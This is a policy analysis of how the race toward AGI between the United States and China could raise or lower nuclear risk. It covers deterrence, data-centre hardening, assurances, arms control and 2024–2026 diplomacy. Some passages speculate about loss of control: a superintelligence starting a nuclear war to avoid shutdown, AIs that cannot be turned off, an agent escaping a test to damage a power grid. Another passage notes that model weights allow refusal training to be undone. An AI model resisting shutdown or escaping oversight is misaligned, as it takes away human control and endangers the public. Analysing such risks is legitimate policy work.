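Better forecasting could help both sides. Kreps suggests that rivals could compare AI forecasts. They wouldn't have to reveal the systems behind them, since each could run its own simulations under shared rules for inputs and outputs. But Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell a good forecast from a dangerously misleading one.

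*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a global security architecture that would maintain enough stability among competing actors. If governments built one soon after AGI arrived, nuclear risk might rise briefly and then fall. Otherwise, it could stay high for as long as new weapons kept appearing.

### If deterrence barely changes

If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive even very advanced AI, nuclear risk will remain part of every serious dispute. Rendall and colleagues think deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, the cumulative chance is 39% over a century and 92% over five centuries.

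This outcome is also the simplest way for nuclear risk to peak early. If leaders fear, as AGI approaches, that it will make their nuclear weapons useless, but the weapons still work after it arrives, the fear should fade and the risk should fall back towards its old level. If leaders had agreed with Fearon all along, they would not have had this fear, and there would probably be no peak.

Governments might fear a disarming strike long after AGI arrives, because they can't easily observe that one would fail, and a year without an attack proves little. Suppose this fear adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of nuclear war during the eight years before AGI, and the added risk then halves every five years. The fear would add 0.16 to the total hazard before AGI and about 0.14 afterwards, so almost half of the added hazard would come after the yearly rate had peaked.

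### If people lose control of AI

Forecasts based on state interests assume that governments decide whether to fight and generally want their countries to survive. If people lost control of a superintelligence, neither assumption would help much in predicting what it would do. Rendall and colleagues write that the AI might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy.

Such an AI might prevent a nuclear war that would destroy its power stations and data centres. It might also start one to keep people from shutting it down, or offer to help a weak government that wanted to dominate the world. In RAND's takeover scenario, "The AGI Coup", cooperating AIs become so important to society that nobody can turn them off. Pavel and colleagues don't try to predict how the takeover would happen, and there is no good basis for predicting how nuclear risk would change.

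### What could bring the risk down

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways advanced AI could make peace easier to keep. They rely mainly on theory and on evidence that richer societies fight less. No one has yet seen how these mechanisms would work between nuclear powers with AGI.

Abundance could reduce the reward for fighting. If AI made everyone much richer, leaders might care more about protecting that wealth than about taking a slightly larger share of it. This would require both sides to benefit and to want things that money can buy. More wealth wouldn't settle who governs Taiwan or Kashmir. Rendall and colleagues also cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI can't end scarcity.

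Abundance would also take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes. If that progress took a decade, incomes would grow by at least 7% a year, so people would be about 15% richer after two years. Even a boom that large probably wouldn't make a government abandon a territorial claim. Robots that could build more robots would speed up growth, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that process to start gradually.

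AI could also verify arms control by searching satellite images, shipping records and sensor data for hidden missiles. Each side would have to trust the system and believe that its rival couldn't use the same data to target its launchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention privacy-preserving surveillance, which might report only whether a state was complying. The inspected state would still need proof that the system hadn't passed on anything else.

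Governments could immediately use AI to study their existing satellite images, but inspections on the ground require a treaty. New START took about a year to negotiate and ten more months to enter into force, and its negotiators could build on decades of earlier agreements. A treaty on AI inspectors would have no such precedent, so the inspectors would be unlikely to reduce the risk much in the first two or three years.

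AI-assisted negotiation could start sooner. AI diplomats could search for compromises that human negotiators had missed. Governments might also let AI delegates exchange secrets, report only the final agreement and then forget everything else. This would help most when private information was blocking a deal, and less when the two sides wanted incompatible things, because, as Fearon notes, AGI can't work out which division of benefits is morally right. He also cites a mathematical result that no procedure can guarantee honest answers about preferences in every kind of collective decision.

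Governments wouldn't have to wait for AGI to use this kind of help. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse worried that officials in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best AI models, but the Pentagon has since promised AI to all its staff. If AI advice made crises safer, some of the benefit would come during the approach period, where it would lower the peak in risk rather than cause a fall after AGI arrived.

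Binding commitments would address the commitment problem directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries programming their automated armed forces to obey a treaty, or giving a neutral "treaty bot" the power to enforce it. But each country would have to be sure that its rival had no hidden forces and no way to override the program. Both countries would also need armed forces that depended heavily on AI, so this remedy would probably take the longest of the four.

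The same technology could make threats of retaliation irrevocable, with the same danger from false alarms as a "dead hand" system.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could both gain by agreeing, before either knows who will win, that the winner will share power. They think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power to a 20% chance of having all of it. For example, if a country values power by the square root of its share, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to accept the deal. The best time to make a binding promise is therefore before AGI, but the technology to enforce it may not exist yet.

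### What could keep the risk high

Weapons research is likely to speed up as soon as AI can do much of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers needed to match it. They expect that effort to grow about 25-fold a year on current trends, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also includes a more cautious calculation. Total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century of progress. Even in a conservative forecast, it grows ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress if thinking were the only limit. But researchers also need laboratories, materials and time for experiments. In one model where extra researchers soon run out of useful work, progress is only about 13 times as fast as usual, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this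 makes their case less clear.

Other experts also take a large speed-up seriously. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of respondents to the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Military power would grow more slowly than knowledge. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and that an army must make thousands of decisions before it can use the swarm. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for delays of a few years before extra research leads to new technology. The most threatening weapons might therefore appear several years after AGI, which makes a late peak in nuclear risk more likely.

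Faster industrial growth could also let states build far more nuclear weapons. This might reduce the chance of war, since a larger arsenal is harder to destroy in a first strike, but any war would do more damage. If the yearly chance of war halved but a war was expected to kill ten times as many people, expected deaths per year would be five times higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals, though some climate scientists disagree. They think it would be much more likely with arsenals many times larger.

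Repeated shifts in power are another danger. If two equal economies grow by 3% and 2% a year, the faster one takes about 71 years to become twice as large as the other. If AI raises those rates to 30% and 20%, this takes less than nine years. Each large shift would give the declining state a new reason to fight, and the leading state might be overtaken more than once. MacAskill and Moorhouse think authoritarian countries might grow faster because they can save and invest more of their output. This danger would last until growth slowed or states found a way to make binding promises.

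Fearon expects AGI to make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop, and he thinks it might also help more states and groups acquire nuclear or radiological ones. The nine states that have nuclear weapons today form 36 pairs, and 15 such states would form 105. Most of those pairs would have no serious quarrel, but there would be more arsenals to guard and more ways for a regional war to turn nuclear. A government might also wrongly blame a rival state for a terrorist attack and retaliate against it.

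The United States and China would also share an interest in keeping these weapons away from terrorists, although Fearon expects cooperation to be very difficult because the same technology has so many peaceful uses. Some of the new dangers might have little to do with nuclear war. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that rapid technological change would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe "for many years", but their prediction includes engineered pandemics and other disasters, so nuclear risk could fall even as the total risk rose.

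### Which outcomes produce an early peak

The table applies these arguments to RAND's eight scenarios. The paths of nuclear risk are inferences from each scenario's assumptions, since Pavel and colleagues don't forecast it. "Arrival" means the point when some state has AGI in wide use.

| RAND scenario | What happens | Likely path of nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies widen their lead, while defence keeps pace with attack | Peak before arrival if rivals still trust their deterrents |
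| Cold War 2 | The United States and China develop equivalent AGI | Peak after arrival if both sides adapt, or a plateau if new weapons keep coming |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI spreads to many states, companies and armed groups | Plateau, perhaps rising as dangerous weapons spread |
| The Corked Bottle | A treaty restricts AGI after an accident, but both powers secretly evade it | Plateau, because the approach period never properly ends |
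| The New '90s | The United States gains a long lead | Peak before arrival if it leaves rival deterrents alone, or after arrival if it tries to remove them |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China gains the lead as the United States weakens | The same two possibilities, with the roles reversed |
| The AGI Coup | AIs escape human control | No reliable forecast |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears permanent decline and takes drastic action before AGI | Peak before arrival |

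Mushroom Cloud Computing is the only scenario built around a war before AGI. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position in it with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when American sanctions convinced Japanese leaders that war was better than decline. They also note that China, unlike Japan, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might hold it back. The scenario describes military pressure on Taiwan and a conflict that could spiral out of control, but despite its name, it describes no use of nuclear weapons.

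In the other scenarios with an early peak, AGI arrives and nuclear deterrence survives. The leading state also has to refrain from threatening its rivals' nuclear forces, and the rivals have to recognize this restraint. Deterrence is quite likely to survive if Fearon is right about the technology. The other two conditions depend on political choices that the leading state would have to make while its power was growing faster than ever before.

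## Measures to keep crises stable before transformative AI

A measure that makes one route to nuclear war less likely can make another more likely. Extra warheads make a disarming first strike harder, but rivals may respond by adding warheads too. Secrecy protects an AI project from spies but leaves rival governments to fear the worst. It therefore helps to ask which route each proposal makes less likely, whether it could be working before AGI arrives, and whether it makes another route more likely. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, governments have perhaps five years, which is enough time to set up a hotline or buy decoys but not to design and build a new class of submarine.

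### Protect, threaten or reassure

An AI race leads to war only if some leader gains a reason to attack and then decides that attacking is a good idea. In Perry World House and RAND's collection, Karl Mueller of RAND focuses on the decision and groups the ways of influencing it into three strategies.

Protection lowers the attacker's chance of success. A government can defend its data centres with interceptors, hide them, harden them, or build so many, including some in allied countries, that losing a few hardly matters. This works without anyone having to believe a promise. But the government has to pay in advance, and an attacker will look for whatever is left undefended. Protection also deters poorly when an attacker loses little by trying. A 5% chance of success is too low to justify a missile strike but can justify a hacking attempt. Mueller also counts destroying the rival's means of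 attack as protection, but if the United States or China did this to the other, it could start the war it was meant to prevent.

Threats of retaliation look cheaper, because both countries already own the forces, but they are hard to make credible. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI projects may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its projects to destroy better ones. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large missile attack on American data centres, but they won't deter someone from quietly corrupting a training run. A clear red line makes a threat more believable, but the rival also learns from it how far it can safely go.

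Reassurance makes peace look better. Mueller thinks Washington and Beijing would find it hard to reassure each other today, because reputations change slowly and suspicious governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Yearly access to American AI services would therefore be a better reward than a single large payment, because China would have nothing to lose once it had the money.

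A government would naturally combine the three strategies, but they can conflict. Sharing AI with a rival may make the rival less suspicious but also give it better tools for an attack. Mueller favours measures that help one strategy without harming the others. Attribution, the ability to work out who carried out a covert attack, is probably the best of these. It discourages sabotage and makes a government less likely to retaliate against the wrong state, and intelligence agencies can start improving it now.

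He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much AGI will increase its power. The US government could follow this advice without giving anything up, and doing so would directly weaken the motive for preventive attack. However, AI companies' statements about AGI get much more attention than the government's, and the companies raise money by promising enormous change.

### Three plans for the years before AGI

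Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their regime of mutual sabotage could need care to stay stable. They want governments to spell out an escalation ladder, so that each knows what response an act would bring. They also want companies to build data centres far from cities, and governments to let each other see what they are used for.

The ladder and the transparency address misjudgement, and governments could begin both within a year or two. Moving data centres away from cities could either lower or raise the risk of nuclear war. A strike that kills fewer people is less likely to lead to nuclear war, but a rival may also be more willing to order it. Suppose remote siting cuts the chance that a missile strike turns nuclear from 6% to 3%. The total risk then falls only if strikes become less than twice as likely. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic, placing likely targets near civilians so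 that escalation looks more probable. That might prevent some attacks, but it would use the residents as hostages and make any attack far more dangerous.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and get better at countering new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. The plan does not involve threatening rival projects, trying to win the AI race, or slowing it down. It is inspired by the Cold War, when each superpower became calmer once it could survive an attack. Similarly, a country has less reason to panic about a rival's AI breakthrough if it can withstand the consequences.

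*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous assessment of the plan, describes two proposed agencies. A Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous foreign applications. The assessment praises the plan's diagnosis but doubts its remedies, because new agencies often slow decisions and resilience work takes money and engineers away from research. It also sees a contradiction in the plan, which rejects the idea that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI but relies on them to spot dangerous AI applications early.

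That contradiction is only partial. Spotting a new network of underwater sensors is easier than working out what a training run will produce, because the sensors have to be installed at sea. The more serious objection is that self-improving AI could widen a lead so fast that a country several months behind might not have time to develop a response to each new weapon.

If only the United States adopts the plan in *Rideout*, the plan also reassures the United States rather than China, which is the country that fears defeat in the usual scenario. Stronger American data centres do not reduce that fear. The plan would do most to avert a preventive attack if China could also ride out an American breakthrough, so the United States would have to tolerate Chinese countermeasures that make American weapons less useful.

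In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr proposes a more reassuring approach, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr points out that Cold War stability came from each side's certainty that the other could retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. That threat could also speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to stop them from attacking.

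| Plan | How it tries to prevent an attack | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM with stabilising steps | Governments give up projects that rivals would sabotage | Rivals can see dangerous projects and disable them without starting a war |
| *Rideout* | Attacks achieve little, and countermeasures blunt new weapons | Countermeasures keep up with AI |
| Restraint, assurance and resilience | Both sides promise not to attack and can survive if the promise fails | Superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly |

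Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others. No single moment would then give one country absolute dominance, so leaders would see none worth fighting over. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic makes this assumption less certain, although faster research at one company is still far from dominance in every field. If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, the promises are the weakest part of the plan, but the investments in resilience would still be useful.

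### When hardening a data centre backfires

Protecting data centres seems like the safest of these measures, but protecting them badly could raise the risk of nuclear war. The worked example of a declining state shows how. The state expects to be helpless later, so waiting is worth 1 and winning now is worth 10. It would lose 50 in a nuclear war and 0.5 from the other effects of any attack. It can attack the rival's AI project with a cyberattack, which has a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, or a missile strike, which has a 6% chance.

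| | No hardening | Better cyber defences only | Cyber and physical defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cyberattack succeeds | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a missile strike succeeds | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Gain from a cyberattack compared with waiting | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Gain from a missile strike compared with waiting | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| What the rival does | Cyberattack | Missile strike | Waits |
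| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | 1% | 6% | No attack |

If the data centres are not hardened, the rival chooses a cyberattack. If they have only good cyber defences, it fires missiles instead, and the nuclear risk rises sixfold. The rival gives up only when the data centres are also fairly safe from missiles. Cyber defences alone can therefore be worse than no hardening, at least against a government this desperate. A less frightened government, for which a missile strike was never worthwhile, would stop attacking once its hackers failed. Even if nobody can get at the computers, an attacker may go after the power supply or the researchers.

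A buried data centre is better protected than an ordinary one but takes longer to build. A rival that sees the construction can tell that an attack will be much harder in a few years, and this kind of shift makes attacking now look attractive.

Hiding the project adds a different danger, because outsiders who can't see a data centre or measure its power use estimate its owner's lead less accurately. In the earlier example, doubling the error in those estimates raised the chance of a false alarm from 2% to 16%. Mazarr's plan has this problem because it calls for concealing and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, even though it also calls for transparency about American intentions.

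The best protection is probably the kind that works even if everyone knows about it. Spare electrical transformers, backup copies of models, isolated networks and extra sites in allied countries make sabotage less useful, and a government can publicise them. It could strengthen cyber and physical defences together, starting with the sites whose loss would do the most harm. It should also keep nuclear warning and command systems out of commercial data centres, so that an attack on an AI company can't be mistaken for the start of an attack on the government's nuclear forces.

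### Promises that a rival might believe

Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean the United States using a decisive strategic advantage to end a rival country's independence, the outcome that rival would fear most. They look for ways to promise credibly that it won't happen. The promise has to cover private companies too. Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that beat the world's best Go players, as evidence of American state power even though a company had built it.

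Even partly successful assurances could make a rival much less willing to attack. In the earlier example, a rival that was 80% sure of each of the three beliefs behind a preventive attack would accept a nuclear risk of up to 2.6%. If American assurances left it only 40% sure of the third belief, that it would be trampled, the limit would fall to 0.3%, and if it were less than about 35% sure, it wouldn't attack at all.

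Spending a lot of money to look peaceful is weak evidence of good faith, because a government that secretly planned to dominate would spend it too and would have even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. A public promise is a little more credible, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China.

Patell and Guest think a deposit that the United States would lose by breaking its word is more promising. For example, it could put a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 10 by dominating its rivals and 6 by keeping its promise. The deposit would then have to be worth more than 4 to that government when it decides whether to attack, and by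 then the American economy may be many times larger than when the deposit was made. Sending the host a fixed share of each year's new chips would help the deposit keep up with that growth. The United States might still take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival.

This is far outside normal policy and would take years to negotiate. Congress could act sooner by requiring presidents to consult it before a first strike of any kind, and by stopping the Pentagon from hiding AI-derived weapons programmes from all but a handful of legislators. The consultation rule would need to be worded to cover AI-run attacks, which might be over in an afternoon and involve no soldiers. A 2014 war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as one that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. That bill failed, as did broader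 ones in 2021 and 2023.

American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would be quick and easy, but developers can rewrite the documents, and models don't always follow them. Making the rule permanent would require an AI that resists changes to its goals, which would be harder to correct if those goals turned out to be wrong.

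Assurances can also frighten the people they are meant for. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for weapons invented by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that it expected to have some soon. Patell and Guest consider this risk smaller than the likely benefit. The risk would be smaller still if the rules covered advanced weapons of every kind and didn't single out AI.

A much stronger country could break a promise to share the benefits of AI, just as it could break a promise not to attack. China would have more confidence in benefits the United States couldn't take back, such as chips and trained models located in China. But providing them would also help China catch up, which many American officials would see as deliberately losing the race.

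### Counting chips, and why arms control fits AI badly

If the United States promised not to build AI that could give it a decisive advantage, China could believe the promise only if it knew that the American systems it had heard about were harmless and that there were no others. Both are hard to prove. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so inspectors would have to show that nobody had altered the model since they tested it.

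Compute accounting addresses the second problem. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check that their owners weren't secretly using large numbers of them. Suppose a country has 10 million chips and a dangerous training run needs 200,000. Inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the chips to rule out a hidden run. If better algorithms cut the number needed to 50,000 two years later, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5%.

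Governments might build such a system on records they want for other reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking chip sales and adding location-checking features to chips so that terrorists can't get them. A country could share some of those records with a rival. This would help most with correcting a common error, the belief that the other side is much further ahead than it is. The records would show little about a country's algorithms, and sharing them could reveal the locations of data centres to someone who wanted to bomb them.

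Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Perry World House and RAND's collection, argue that problems like these put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology is a small, separate part of a country's armed forces and economy, so inspectors could visit a nuclear plant without learning much about the host's tanks or its other industries. With AI, an inspector who saw enough to check for military uses would also see trade secrets and weaknesses in the armed forces, while one who saw less couldn't tell a delivery drone from a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think the idea of an international AI inspectorate, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, is fundamentally flawed.

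One proposal is to make military AI look different from civilian AI. Its historical example is the long-range rocket. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Then both governments put missiles in underground silos so that they would survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Observers could then tell them apart, although nobody had chosen the designs for that purpose.

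Separate hardware, isolated networks or a digital watermark in military systems might distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect a "cartel" of leading states and companies to set the standards. Companies would join to keep their access to government contracts and rich markets. A cartel avoids the years of bargaining a universal treaty would take.

The proposal would reduce misjudgement about weapons in the field. Military drones with recognisable systems are harder to hide among civilian ones, and commanders are less likely to fire on a cargo drone by mistake. Watermarking drones would do much less to reduce fear of AGI itself, because a general-purpose model that could invent new weapons would be alarming even in a civilian laboratory. The Pentagon is also making military and civilian AI harder to tell apart by giving commercial AI models to its whole workforce.

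Vaynman and Volpe assume that the leading powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that everyone will hear about breakthroughs. If a company keeps its best models and methods private, their case for arms control, like everyone else's, becomes harder to make.

### More time and safer nuclear forces

Measures for nuclear forces have a big advantage over measures for AI because governments have decades of experience with nuclear measures, which reduce the risk of nuclear war whether or not AGI causes it.

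| Measure | Danger it reduces | How soon it could work | What it might make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys and backup communications | Fear of a disarming first strike | Months to a few years | Rivals may count decoys as real launchers |
| Not relying on launch on warning | War by false alarm | Months, if enough weapons would survive an attack | Fear of losing weapons on the ground |
| Hotlines and notice of missile tests | Misjudgement in a crisis | Months | A false sense of security if nobody answers |
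| Human control of launch | War by machine error | Months for a promise, much longer for any checks | Worry that an attack on the leadership would prevent retaliation |

Fearon writes that redundant communications and secure control systems should be a priority even with today's technology. They should come first among these measures because a submarine that can still receive orders after an attack doesn't need to fire early. Backup radios also don't threaten anyone, while extra warheads take longer to build and are much easier for a rival to misread.

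More survivable weapons also give leaders time to think. Suppose officers can explain half of the remaining false alarms in every three minutes of checking. About 3% of false alarms would still be unexplained after 15 minutes, compared with 12.5% after nine, so losing six minutes would make an unexplained false alarm four times as common at the moment of decision. A president who knows that the submarines will survive can wait to see whether any warheads land, rather than having to decide before then.

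During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. The United States and China have had such links for years, but they help only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. An agreement to give notice of every such test would require little of either government, and they could sign it without settling anything about AI.

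### From the Biden–Xi statement to the Trump–Xi talks

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time leaders of the two countries had agreed on this. They reached this narrow agreement even though China had suspended wider arms control talks four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

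The statement sets no limit on how much a leader may rely on an AI to report an attack or recommend a response before giving the order. It was also a promise between two leaders, one of whom left office two months later. Congress gave the American commitment a firmer basis in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

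According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in major military actions in general. That is broader but less precise than the 2024 wording, which is probably still the clearest joint commitment on nuclear launch. Repeating the 2024 wording, with an agreed meaning, would be one of the easiest things for the two governments to do.

The Washington summit of September 2026 produced the most on AI itself, but accounts differ on how much. The White House said the leaders had agreed to create a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes only an agreement to keep talking and to discuss a way of notifying each other. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had brought "no specific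 new AI developments". The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two biggest AI powers had a duty to keep AI under human control. But Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard. Two months later in Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI.

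Analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the US-China AI channel might matter more in the long run than the summit's trade deals. They may be right, because a channel addresses misjudgement and could work within months. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and damaged a Chinese power grid, China would have trouble telling Washington's denial from a saboteur's. Through a trusted channel, officials could share technical evidence within hours. China would still have to believe it, which is more likely if the two sides have already practised on minor incidents.

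A channel does nothing to solve the commitment problem or show who is ahead. RAND's model of the race suggests that countries will still have reasons to accelerate until they coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. Each government would have to understand the dangers and know that the other understood them. Regular talks between technical experts could build some of that knowledge, even if they never produced a treaty.

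### The labs' proposals to pace AI

AI companies began proposing limits of their own in late 2026. In September, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the move a rare moment of agreement between major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

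A limit needs a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing it partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, its perplexity is:

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

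A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing evenly among eight options. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a score that no lab could go below until it had shown that its safeguards worked.

A shared measure of AI capabilities could calm rivals by making their estimates of each other more accurate. If the American lead were modest, China could see that from a measure it trusted and would be less likely to attack because of a false alarm. A limit would also give governments warning of the next step in time to negotiate.

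But perplexity is a poor measure of the capabilities that worry a rival government. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Labs could also stay within the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much more useful without making it better at predicting text. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) had a similar complaint about benchmarks in general, and wanted governments to watch for AI that could automate much of research, work alone for long periods or change the outcome of a war.

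An accurate measurement could also cause alarm if it confirmed that the American lead was large and growing. Whether the limit then helped would depend on how it was raised. Suppose American labs reach the limit six months before Chinese labs and then stop. If all labs must wait for shared safeguards, and those take six months, the Chinese labs catch up. If each lab must instead prove its own safeguards, the Chinese labs wait as long as the American labs did, and the six-month gap returns.

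The shared wait would reassure China much more, but the United States would like it much less because it would mean giving up the American lead. Trump was resisting calls to slow AI down even before anyone proposed that. A limit on American labs alone would also give up the lead, without any Chinese concession in return.

The labs could start measuring themselves on a common scale within months, and outsiders can already test Chinese models whose weights are public. Unreleased models on both sides would be the hardest to cover, because they matter most to a nervous government and companies have the strongest commercial reasons to keep them secret. An agreement among companies also wouldn't bind either country's armed forces or intelligence agencies. A common scale could lower the risk of war only if the officials who advise Trump and Xi trusted the numbers, and the two governments' AI talks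 are the obvious place to find out whether they would.
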